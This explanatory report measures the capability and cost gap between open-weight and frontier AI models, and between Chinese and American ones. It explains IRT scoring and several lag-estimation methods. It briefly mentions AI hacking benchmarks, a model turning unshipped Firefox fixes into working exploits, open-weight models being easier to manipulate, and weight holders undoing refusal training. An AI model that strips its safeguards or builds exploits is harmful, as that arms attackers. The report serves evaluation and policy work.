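# Measuring how far open-weight AI models trail the frontier in capability and cost, by country

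## What is compared, and why the gap matters

An open-weight AI model is one that anyone can download and run, because its developer has released its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an answer. A closed model stays on the computers of its developer or a partner, and customers can use it only through a service. The most capable models of recent years have been closed and American, while the most capable open-weight models now come mostly from China and often cost less to use. Governments, security specialists and companies that buy AI now routinely ask how far behind these open-weight models are and how much cheaper.

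Several bodies publish estimates of the gap. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, compares the best American and Chinese models on a mixed set of tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares open and closed models on hacking skills alone. Epoch AI, a research organisation, compares American models with Chinese ones and open models with closed ones, using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that combines results from many tests. A frontier model is one that scored higher at its release than any earlier model.

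### Benchmarks, tokens and prices

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the results. CAISI built one called CTF-Archive-Diamond, which consists of 285 difficult "capture the flag" challenges in which the solver has to break into a piece of software. In results that CAISI published in May 2026, OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5 solved 71% of them, and V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, solved an estimated 32%. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, GPT-5.5 scored 96% and V4 Pro scored 90%. Because the gap between two models depends heavily on the test, evaluators combine many benchmarks into one capability score. A benchmark can also be a single long task, such as an AISI benchmark in which a model attempts a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines and is scored by the number of steps it completes.

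Language models read and write text in tokens, which are often shorter than a word. The list price is what a developer publicly charges per million tokens, with different rates for tokens the model reads and tokens it writes. For V4 Pro, CAISI used $1.74 per million tokens read and $3.48 per million written, against $0.75 and $4.50 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. Which model is cheaper therefore depends on the mix of reading and writing in a job, and on how many tokens each model uses to reach an answer. Cost per completed task, which is total spending on a set of tasks divided by the number solved, accounts for both the mix and the number of tokens.

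### Degrees of openness

Kimi K3 is a recent open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI released it on 16 July 2026, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). K3 was not yet open-weight at that point. Moonshot had announced the weights for the end of the month, so AISI was still waiting to test it. Closed models current in December 2026 included OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which appeared that month in safety tests covered by iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

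Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, a policy brief written with the DigiChina project, describes openness as a gradient. Epoch AI divides downloadable models into those with unrestricted, restricted and non-commercial licences. It divides the rest into models that other software can call through an API, models that work only inside a hosted product, and models with no public access. Comparing open with closed models reduces these six categories to two. This matters little if the concern is misuse, because criminals will ignore the licence, but it matters to companies that want to build products on a model, because they have to follow the licence's terms.

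Downloadable models give users more control. AISI notes that users can host such a model privately, adapt it, and rely on it not to change or disappear. But this control also takes away most of the developer's means of preventing misuse. The developer cannot monitor private copies or ban their users, people with the weights can often undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, and nobody can recall a model once copies have spread.

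### Two comparisons that reports merge

AI models can be compared by release policy (open or closed) or by national industry (Chinese or American). The two comparisons are easy to confuse because, according to Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, US companies "keep even their trailing models closed" while China apparently shares its best. The same model can therefore represent either China or open weights. DeepSeek V4 Pro represents China in CAISI's lag estimate, which covers the most capable publicly released models of the two countries, and open weights in AISI's estimate.

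A test from November 2026 shows the problem with treating country and openness as the same thing. The Israeli firm A Security had seven models look for planted vulnerabilities in web applications. Two were Chinese open-weight models, and five were closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. The Chinese models did best, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reported the result by nationality, though with caveats about cost and set-up. Because the test included no closed Chinese model and no open American one, the result cannot be attributed to either country or openness. The test also left out Anthropic's models, so it did not compare the Chinese models with the whole American frontier.

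Epoch AI's tables record access and country in separate columns, and the two labels come apart in both directions:

| Model | Developer | Open against closed | China against the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | Closed | United States |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | Open | United States |
| Gemma 4 31B | Google DeepMind | Open, restricted use | United States |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot | Open | China |
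| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Alibaba | Closed | China |
| Mistral Large 2 | Mistral AI | Open, non-commercial | Neither (France) |
| Mistral Medium 3 | Mistral AI | Closed | Neither (France) |

For most of the record, counting only open-weight models has made little difference to China's score, but it makes a large difference to America's. In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which covers models up to December 2025, the top Chinese entry is Alibaba's closed Qwen3-Max at 145.27, followed by Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, released two months earlier, at 145.26. The best American open-weight model in that table, gpt-oss-120b, scored 139.63. American open-weight models still trailed Chinese ones a year later, when *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

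China's best models may not stay open. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expect that developers will release basic models freely, frontier models will go through a security review, and the most sensitive ones will remain inside China. If that happens, open-weight models could fall further behind the frontier while China as a country does not, and a single figure for "Chinese open models" would not show this.

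### Which country a model belongs to

Epoch AI assigns each model to the country or countries of the organisation that developed it. Applying that rule takes judgement, and Google DeepMind is a difficult case. Epoch AI lists Chinchilla, a 2022 model from before DeepMind became Google DeepMind, under the United Kingdom alone, and the later Gemini models under both the United Kingdom and the United States. In the table behind its May 2026 comparison, it lists Google DeepMind under the United States only.

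Epoch AI reports as a headline finding that every frontier model since 2023 was developed in the United States. This holds only if models listed jointly under the United States and another country count as American. Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scored 153.99 in the accompanying data, above every earlier model, and is listed under both the United States and the United Kingdom. How such models are counted matters even more for Europe because, without Google DeepMind, its best entry in the late-2025 table is Mistral Medium 3, at 134.88.

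Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026), which reworks Epoch AI's data, assigns systems to countries by the location of the authors' primary organisation. Under either rule, a model's country doesn't depend on where it runs or what it was built from. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on rented cloud hardware, and the model still counts as Chinese. If an American firm trains Alibaba's Qwen weights further, the resulting model counts as American. *Two Loops* (2026), from the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, counts more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen on the sharing site Hugging Face.

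### Score gap, time lag and cost gap

Suppose a trailing model comes out on date D with capability score S. Let F(D) be the best score that any leading model has reached by then, and T(S) the date on which a leading model first reached S or more. Then:

- score gap = F(D) − S
- time lag = D − T(S)

This report calculates the lag with the formula that *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applied to the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis. In June 2026 the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on that index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The score gap was therefore nine points and the time lag 3.4 months, and converting one into the other requires knowing how fast the frontier had been moving. The lag measures how long ago a leading model had the follower's current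 score. The follower may take a different amount of time to reach the leader's current score.

Reports that use different quantities can leave opposite impressions. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cites a 2.7% difference in score between the top American and Chinese models, from Stanford's AI Index. The article appeared in April 2026, the same month CAISI ran the tests that put China about eight months behind. The two figures come from different tests, but even on the same scale, a small difference in score can correspond to many months.

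The cost gap is the difference in what two models cost for the same work, and it depends on which models are compared. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a model of similar ability, rather than with the American frontier, and found V4 Pro cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. On CAISI's scale, V4 Pro scored 800, GPT-5.4 mini 749 and GPT-5.5 1260. Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) credits Chinese models with "something like 90%" of an American model's capabilities at a fraction of the cost. That compares models of unequal ability, and a buyer who needs the capabilities the Chinese models lack would not save money by choosing them.

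### Who uses the figures

The lag between closed and open models gives cyber defenders time to prepare. AISI says those with access to the best closed models can use it to find and fix weaknesses before similar capabilities circulate without safeguards. Which country an open model comes from hardly matters here, and a general capability score may mislead, since AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other skills. Cost also matters because it determines how many attackers can afford to use the open models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report in which the open-weight GLM 5.3 turned published but not yet shipped Firefox security fixes into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each.

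Trade and security officials want the national comparison. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022, as DigiChina recounts, and the distance between the two countries' models is one piece of evidence on whether the restrictions work. According to NIST, President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models, and CAISI must also assess the state of international competition. *Sharper* (2026), from the think tank CNAS, names two decisions facing Washington: whether to restrict China's access to chips and how to regulate Chinese open models. These decisions require different measurements, because chip policy concerns everything China can build, including models it never releases, while a rule on open models concerns what anyone can download.

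Buyers look at price first, then at whether a model is good enough for the job and whether they can run it themselves. USCC argues that low prices and open release reinforce each other, because more users produce more feedback and improvements, which bring in more users. Once a model can handle a company's tasks, its remaining distance from the frontier doesn't matter to that company's choice.

The gap also matters to people who ask how far a leading developer could slow down for the sake of safety. They need to know its lead over its nearest rival, which need not be Chinese or open. A developer six months ahead could in principle spend up to six months on extra testing before a rival caught up, provided the rival covers the remaining ground as fast as the leader did. In Epoch AI's May 2026 table, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scores 158.2, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro 156.6, Anthropic's Claude Opus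 4.7 156.2, and the open-weight Kimi K2.6 151.6. OpenAI could therefore have had a comfortable lead over every open-weight model but almost none over its American competitors.

### From a gap to pressure on safety

Together, these uses form a chain of inference. The gap is calculated from benchmark results and prices. If it is steady enough, it can be used to forecast how close cheaper rivals will be in a year or two. That forecast is then supposed to have implications for safety investment, meaning the money, staff, computing power and development time that developers give to reducing their models' risks.

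A measured gap is only as reliable as the tests and prices behind it, and a developer's choice of tests can make its model look better than it is. DeepSeek's published results put V4 Pro level with American models about two months old, while CAISI's tests put it level with one about eight months old. Even a sound measurement may be a poor guide to the future. AISI says its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

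The last link is partly financial. Brookings argues that cheap Chinese models are starting to undermine the business logic of OpenAI and Anthropic, and *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) suggests that America's bet on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. Losing business, or just expecting a rival to catch up soon, might lead a developer to cut safety work. The same pressure might also lead it to do more. In safety tests run by the startup Gray Swan and reported by iAfrica, open-weight models were generally easier to manipulate than closed ones, so a company that cannot compete on price may decide to compete on safety.

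## Scoring models that took different tests on one scale

The simplest way to combine benchmarks is to average each model's percentages, but the average can mislead when models have taken different tests. In CAISI's results from May 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 72.1% on nine benchmarks and GPT-5.4 mini averaged 72.8% on eight. GPT-5.4 mini has no score on the ninth, a set of abstract puzzles called ARC-AGI-2, because its run had technical problems. V4 Pro equalled or beat GPT-5.4 mini on all eight tests that both models took, but its 46% on ARC-AGI-2 pulled its average below GPT-5.4 mini's.

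Missing results are normal. For *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho, Denain and colleagues collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Benchmarks also saturate, often within months, as the best models come to get nearly everything right. Ho and colleagues expect that OpenAI's o1 and o3 would both ace WinoGrande, an early test of common sense, and that the much older GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, so neither test can show that the later model in each pair is better.

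### CAISI's one-parameter model

CAISI deals with this through item response theory (IRT), a method from educational testing. When a group of students answers a set of exam questions, the pattern of right and wrong answers shows both which students are strong and which questions are hard. CAISI treats AI models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. It uses the simplest version, the one-parameter logistic (1PL) model, which has three parts:

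- each AI model i has an ability θᵢ
- each task j has a difficulty δⱼ
- model i solves task j with probability σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. A model has a 50% chance of success when its ability equals the difficulty, an 88% chance when its ability is 2 higher, and a 12% chance when it is 2 lower.

CAISI estimates each model's ability (θ) and each task's difficulty (δ) by finding the values that best fit a table of results. A task that strong models fail gets a high difficulty, so a model that took mostly hard tasks isn't penalized for its low percentage. Two models need not have taken the same tests, as long as enough tasks connect them through other models. The fit put V4 Pro slightly above GPT-5.4 mini, while the raw averages put it below. The fit can also estimate missing results. CAISI ran only some of the tasks in the hacking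 benchmark CTF-Archive-Diamond and used the fit to estimate V4 Pro's score of 32%.

CTF-Archive-Diamond has more than nine times as many tasks as the mathematics test OTIS-AIME 2025, so counting every task equally would give hacking far more weight than mathematics. CAISI gave equal weight to five domains (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and to each benchmark within a domain. These weights are a judgement about what general capability consists of. V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 badly in cyber and abstract reasoning but nearly matched it in mathematics, so moving weight from mathematics to the other two would probably widen the gap. The mix of domains has already changed once. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) lists results in four domains and leaves out abstract reasoning.

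### From points to odds

The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 50% chance means odds of 1 and a 90% chance means odds of 9. In the 1PL model, the odds that an AI model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ are e^(θ − δ). Dividing one AI model's odds by another's on the same task cancels the difficulty and leaves e^(θ₁ − θ₂). A given difference in ability therefore multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task.

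CAISI rescales abilities so that a 400-point gap multiplies the odds by 10, as in chess Elo ratings. A gap of any size multiplies the odds by 10^(gap/400), so 200 points multiply them by about 3. GPT-5.5 (1260) leads V4 Pro (800) by 460 points, which multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14.

| V4 Pro's chance on a task | V4 Pro's odds | GPT-5.5's odds | GPT-5.5's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
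| 10% | 0.11 | 1.6 | 61% |
| 50% | 1 | 14 | 93% |
| 90% | 9 | 127 | 99% |

The same gap in ability means a difference in success rate of 51 percentage points on a task that V4 Pro usually fails and 9 on one that it usually solves. CAISI gives both models' scores a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 28 points. If the two errors are independent, the 95% interval for the gap is about 420 to 500 points, which corresponds to an odds ratio of 11 to 18.

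The factor of 14 applies to single tasks. The factors calculated from CAISI's percentages for whole benchmarks are smaller. GPT-5.5's odds of success are about five times V4 Pro's on CTF-Archive-Diamond and only 1.3 times on FrontierScience, a set of olympiad-style science problems. Whole-benchmark factors should be somewhat smaller, because every benchmark contains tasks that both models solve and tasks that neither can, and these dilute the difference. But dilution is unlikely to explain a factor as low as 1.3, so V4 Pro seems to be closer to GPT-5.5 on science than its overall score implies.

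### The slope in the Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI grew out of the paper by Ho and colleagues, who work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind, whose own models the index ranks, paid for the research. The formula adds one quantity to CAISI's:

expected score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. On ARC-AGI, an earlier set of abstract puzzles with a slope of 0.21, a model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80%. On WeirdML, a machine-learning test with a slope of 0.08, it needs about 35. A benchmark with a steeper slope separates models near its difficulty more sharply, but over a narrower range of capability.

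The same gap in ECI points therefore corresponds to different odds ratios on different benchmarks. In Epoch AI's May 2026 table, GPT-5.5 leads the open-weight Kimi K2.6 by 6.6 points. With the slopes above, the formula predicts scores of about 94% for GPT-5.5 and 79% for Kimi K2.6 on ARC-AGI, an odds ratio of about 4. On WeirdML, it predicts about 74% and 62%, an odds ratio of only 1.7.

The ECI uses percentage scores for whole benchmarks, whereas CAISI uses results on individual tasks. Ho and colleagues chose whole-benchmark scores because many benchmarks publish only an average. The drawback is that if someone split a benchmark into two halves and entered them separately, its questions would count double. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call for evaluators to publish results question by question, which would let the ECI be fitted in the same way as CAISI's scale.

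The formula doesn't fix the scale's zero point or the size of a unit. Adding 50 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving every slope. Ho and colleagues set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1, which put GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The published index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI warns in its *FAQ* that a model's score can shift when new results enter the fit, even if nobody has retested that model.

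To estimate uncertainty, Epoch AI uses a Bayesian fit, which produces many plausible sets of capabilities, difficulties and slopes. A model's ECI is the average of its values across these sets, and its 90% credible interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The two anchor models have no interval because their scores are fixed by definition, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. ECI intervals will look narrower than CAISI's partly because they cover 90% rather than 95%.

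It's less clear that equal distances on the scale are equal gains. According to Epoch AI, a jump from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on an effective altruism forum, likens the ECI to IQ, where modelling assumptions determine the intervals. The essay has the better argument, because one could stretch the top of the scale, change the shape of the curve to match, and still predict exactly the same test scores. Stretching the scale would change the gaps between models and any trend line drawn through their scores, but not the models' order or a time lag that depends only on when a leading model first reached a score.

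The formula predicts real scores fairly well. For benchmarks with more than 40 results, Ho and colleagues report an average R² of 0.81, where 1 would be a perfect match. Their capability scores also track the length of task (in human working time) that a model can complete, which is not one of the formula's inputs. The R² between capability scores and task length is 0.85, compared with 0.75 when using only scores on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond.

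### Weighted averages and users' votes

Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index is a weighted average of benchmark scores. The company gives every model it ranks the same tests, so it doesn't have to compare models that took different ones. When every model has taken the same tasks, a 1PL model ranks them in the same order as an average with the same weights, and only the spacing differs. Averaging CAISI's percentages with equal weight for each domain gives 63 for V4 Pro and 83 for GPT-5.5. On that average, a future model that solved every task would lead GPT-5.5 by only 17 points, however much more capable it was, whereas an IRT scale has no such ceiling.

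Arena, a website where people compare AI models, needs no answer key. A user enters a request, two unnamed models respond, and the user votes for the better response. The rating formula has the same form as CAISI's, with an opponent in place of the task. A model rated R₁ beats one rated R₂ with odds of 10^((R₁ − R₂)/400). According to the essay on the y-axis, such ratings are meaningful as chances of winning, but they don't translate into anything beyond beating other models. Epoch AI leaves Arena ratings out of the ECI, which can only use scores between 0 and 1.

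| Scale | What goes in | What a gap means |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Results on individual tasks | The same factor in odds on every task |
| ECI | Percentages on whole benchmarks | A factor in odds that depends on the benchmark's slope |
| Artificial Analysis | Percentages on a common set of tests | Percentage points, which shrink as tests saturate |
| Arena | Users' votes between two responses | Odds of winning a vote |

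If two models have Arena ratings of 1,500 and 1,460, the higher-rated one should win about 56% of votes between them. The ratings differ by 2.7%, the figure that Caixin Global quoted for the top American and Chinese models, but this percentage is meaningless because the scale has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 to every rating would cut it to 1.6%, even though the votes would be the same.

The same two models could still be many months apart on CAISI's scale. If both handle most everyday requests well, Arena voters will choose between them by tone, layout and length, and a large difference on hard tasks will barely affect their ratings. If the leading models gained only five points a month on Arena, a 40-point gap would equal eight months of progress.

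### Few models, many tasks

AI evaluators have few models and many questions, whereas exam boards often have thousands of candidates and a few dozen questions. CAISI fitted its scale to 35 models, and one of its benchmarks alone, the programming test SWE-bench Verified, has 489 tasks.

Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested what happens under these conditions. They took realistic task characteristics and distributions of ability from six widely used benchmarks and used three common IRT models to simulate tables of answers. In a simulation the true abilities and difficulties are known, so the researchers could check how well different estimation tools recovered them. They compared four tools that recent studies had used:

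- marginal maximum likelihood, the traditional choice in educational testing
- Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws many plausible sets of values
- variational inference, which approximates such a set of draws more cheaply
- a neural network with two branches, one for the models and one for the tasks

In simulations covering 18,000 conditions, the classical tools could become too slow or demanding to run on large benchmarks. The tools that did scale could give unreliable rankings and task characteristics when there were few models or their abilities did not follow a bell curve.

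Both conditions may apply to CAISI, which had few models and concentrated on leading ones. Using the 1PL model helps, since it has only one number to estimate per task. But CAISI does not name the estimation tool in either of its two evaluations, so settling the question would require the fuller account of the method that it promised in May 2026. The ECI is less exposed to this problem because its original fit used 179 models to characterise only 38 benchmarks. Its main weakness is the number of model-benchmark pairs with no score.

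*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) fitted IRT to the answers of just 12 models, then removed one model at a time and estimated the task difficulties again. The new estimates correlated with the originals at 0.97 or higher on every benchmark, which suggests that a dozen models can give stable estimates of which tasks are hard. Those estimates could still be wrong if all 12 models share the same peculiarities, and the test did not check whether the models themselves were ranked in the right order.

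### Saturated tests

IRT handles saturated benchmarks better than an average does, but it can't measure differences in ability that the tests no longer show. In CAISI's July 2026 results, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6%, 95.5% and 97.8% on the three mathematics benchmarks, while Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a far stronger model on hacking and software, scored 99.5%, 97.7% and 95.0%. On these tests, a few slips or faulty questions can decide which model is ahead. If a model solved every task in the set, its best-fitting ability would be infinite, because raising the estimate would always improve the fit.

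Epoch AI guards against this by including a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, after an adjustment that makes benchmarks comparable. It also treats a perfect score as 99.9%. These rules don't add harder tests, however, and *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a guide to Anthropic's own use of the method, notes that most benchmarks were below Mythos Preview's level, which widened the uncertainty in its score. New and very hard benchmarks have the opposite problem. Ho and colleagues think their fit overestimates how difficult these benchmarks are, because few models have yet done well on them.

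Most of the uncertainty in the gap between a leader and a follower may come from the leader's score, because few benchmarks can distinguish between models near the top of the scale, while many still can in the range where followers usually score.

### More than one ability

All of these scales give a model a single number, which works only if models that are better at one thing tend to be better at everything. This is largely true. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks (0.79 within the same category and 0.68 across categories). These figures overstate how closely the benchmarks agree on current models because, as Epoch AI points out, models released years apart differ on almost any task.

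Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis to look for other abilities in the same data. This method finds the weighted sums of benchmark scores that account for most of the variation between models. The first component had positive weights on all the main benchmarks and captured about half the variation. The second, which was only borderline significant, was higher for models that are good at long computer tasks and poor at vision and mathematics. The five models with the highest scores on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. The general component might reflect one underlying ability, or it might arise because developers work on many unrelated skills at once. In the second case, a follower could catch up on the skills it had worked on and stay far behind on the others.

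One remedy is to estimate several abilities for each model. In multidimensional IRT, each task weights these abilities differently, and a model's strength in one can make up for weakness in another. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with ordinary IRT, using 65 models' answers to 109,564 questions. Its multidimensional version had one general ability that affects every question and three narrower ones. From a new model's answers to only 16 questions, it predicted the model's scores on 112 unseen sets of tasks with an average error of less than 7 percentage points. It generally did better than the one-dimensional version, though the two were about level when each was limited to 32 or fewer questions chosen in advance. The main analysis excluded reasoning models, which work through a problem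 at length before answering. Frontier models have been reasoning models since o1, so the result may not fully apply to them.

Ho and colleagues suggest a multidimensional version of the ECI as future work, but it would need more data. Because most of the scores are missing, quite different sets of abilities can explain the known ones equally well, and researchers have to add assumptions to choose between them.

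Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cyber. *Domain-specific ECI* explains that a model with a Math ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well at mathematics as expected of a model with a general score of 160. Because the method scales each index to the general one, the indices show which models are stronger in some domains than others, but not whether mathematics is improving faster than software engineering. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude score higher on the software index than on the general one. Claude's shortfall in mathematics may be closing, since the Math ECIs of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 are both within a point of their general scores.

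CAISI fits a separate scale for cyber capabilities. It found that GLM-5.2 was similar to one American model, GPT-5.2 (released in December 2025), in overall capabilities and to another, Claude Opus 4.6 (released two months later), in cyber capabilities.

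## Turning a difference in score into months

An evaluator has to combine scores with release dates to express a score gap in months. There are at least four ways to do this, and for the same models on the same day, the longest estimate can be almost twice the shortest.

Kimi K3 makes a convenient example because, when Moonshot released it on 16 July 2026, it scored higher than any earlier Chinese or open-weight model. Epoch AI's data from 1 September 2026 give it an ECI of 157.3. The last four American models to set a record before it were:

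| Model | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 156.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 158.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 161.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 162.5 |

### Four ways to estimate a lag

**Looking back** uses the formula already applied to GLM-5.2, which counts from the day a leading model first reached the trailing model's score:

lag = D − T(S)

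The first American model to reach 157.3 was GPT-5.4 Pro, on 5 March. K3 was therefore 133 days, or 4.4 months, behind.

**Trend lines** replace individual models with a line for each side. If the leading side's line is a₁ + b₁t and the trailing side's is a₂ + b₂t, the lag at date t is the horizontal distance between them:

lag = t − (a₂ + b₂t − a₁) / b₁

Twelve Chinese models, from DeepSeek-R1 to K3, each set a new national record between January 2025 and July 2026. The best-fitting line through their scores rises 10.7 points a year and reaches 154.2 on 16 July 2026. Epoch AI's line for the frontier, which rises 14 points a year, passed 154.2 in late November 2025, so the lag is 7.8 months. Because the frontier's line is steeper, the lag grows by about a quarter of a month every month.

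**Dividing the gap by the pace** needs only the two best scores on a given day and the frontier's yearly gain, v:

lag in months = 12 × score gap / v

On 16 July the best American score was Claude Fable 5's 162.5, which was 5.2 points above K3's. At 14 points a year, that gap is 4.4 months.

**Looking forward** starts from a leading model released on date D′ with score S′, and waits for the date M(S′) on which a trailing model first scores at least as high:

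wait = M(S′) − D′

OpenAI released GPT-5, which scored 150.0, on 7 August 2025. The first Chinese model to reach that score was Z.ai's GLM-5.1, released 8.0 months later, on 7 April 2026.

Looking forward is difficult because some waits haven't ended. Thirteen American models set a record between September 2024 and June 2026. By 1 September 2026, Chinese models had matched ten of them, after 6.5 months on average. GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5 remained unmatched after 5.9, 4.3 and 2.8 months. Leaving these three out would bias the estimate downwards, because a recent model can only enter the average if a rival matched it quickly. Treating their waits as if they ended on 1 September would also make the estimate too low.

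Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. They usually use the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which treats each unfinished wait as lasting "at least this long". For each wait length at which a match occurred, it takes the models that had gone unmatched for that long and calculates the share that remained unmatched. It then multiplies these shares together, from the shortest wait to the longest. The running product first falls below one half at 7.1 months, which is the estimated median wait. The median for the ten matched models alone is 6.6 months. Neither figure is very precise, because only six Chinese releases ended all ten waits.

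| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Looking back from K3 | 4.4 months |
| Trend lines on 16 July 2026 | 7.8 months |
| Gap divided by pace on 16 July 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Looking forward, median for 13 models | 7.1 months |

Looking back is useful to a company that wants to know how old K3's abilities are, while looking forward is more useful to a developer that wants to know how long a new model is likely to stay ahead.

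Forecasting can also estimate a lag when the trailing group has not yet matched a frontier model's score. In the Substack post *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) extended a Chinese trend line until it reached an estimated ECI of 161 for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The line reaches that score in March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview was announced. Unlike a Kaplan–Meier estimate, this forecast depends on the trend continuing.

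### Eight points and four months

Epoch AI's May 2026 comparison of open and closed models gives an average score gap of 8 points and an average lag of four months. These figures seem inconsistent. The frontier has gained about 15 points a year since April 2024, and at that pace 8 points would take 6.4 months. At the 14 points a year in the September data, 8 points would take 6.9 months.

This is mostly because of how Epoch AI treats ties. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the frontier model was not significantly better. To test this, it drew random samples of its benchmark results, with repeats allowed, and refitted the ECI to each one. If the open model beat a past frontier model in at least 5% of these refits, Epoch AI counted it as having caught up. An open model could therefore count as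 having caught up with a closed model that had a higher score.

This can shorten a lag. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 in the May table. The first frontier model to score higher was Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, which scored 153.5. On scores alone, K2.6 was 5.0 months behind. But if K2.6 beat Gemini 3 Pro, but no later frontier model, in 5% of the refits, the count would start on 11 December 2025, when GPT-5.2 Pro overtook Gemini 3 Pro, and the lag would be 4.3 months.

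According to Epoch AI, the average lag rises from four months to six if the open model must score strictly higher. The tie rule therefore accounts for about two months, or 2.5 points at 15 points a year. Rounding could explain the rest, since an average gap of 7.5 points would round to 8 and equals exactly six months at that pace. The frontier's uneven progress may also contribute, but the page doesn't separate these effects.

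Six months is the better central estimate. Four months is closer to the shortest lag that the data plausibly allow, because the tie rule counts uncertainty in the open model's favor every day. Ties are also more likely when scores are less certain, so testing models on fewer benchmarks could shorten the measured lag without any change in what the models can do.

Epoch AI used a similar rule in October 2025, when it calculated an average lag of 3.5 months since January 2023. It counted DeepSeek-V2 as having matched GPT-4 after about 14 months, although DeepSeek-V2 scored 125 and GPT-4 scored 126. The October figure averages the lag over levels of capability, so each ECI point counts equally, whereas the May figure averages over days. If open models don't improve for three months, those months add about 90 long lags to a daily average but no new levels to an average over capability. This change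 in method could explain part of any difference between the two results.

### Jumps between releases

Developers release models every few weeks or months, so the best score on each side rises in steps. As scaling01 points out, a trailing model will rarely match a leading model's score exactly, so the evaluator has to choose whether to measure the lag from the leading model just above it or the one just below. K3 scored between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro. Its lag is 4.4 months if measured from GPT-5.4 Pro, the higher scorer, and 5.3 months if measured from GPT-5.3 Codex.

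Looking back measures the lag from the upper neighbour's release, which tends to make it too short because OpenAI presumably passed K3's level at some point between the two neighbours' releases. Looking forward measures from the release of the lower neighbour, GPT-5.3 Codex, to that of K3. This tends to make the lag too long, because K3 exceeded that model's score and Moonshot may have had an equally good model earlier. Drawing a straight line between the two neighbours gives a compromise of about 4.9 months.

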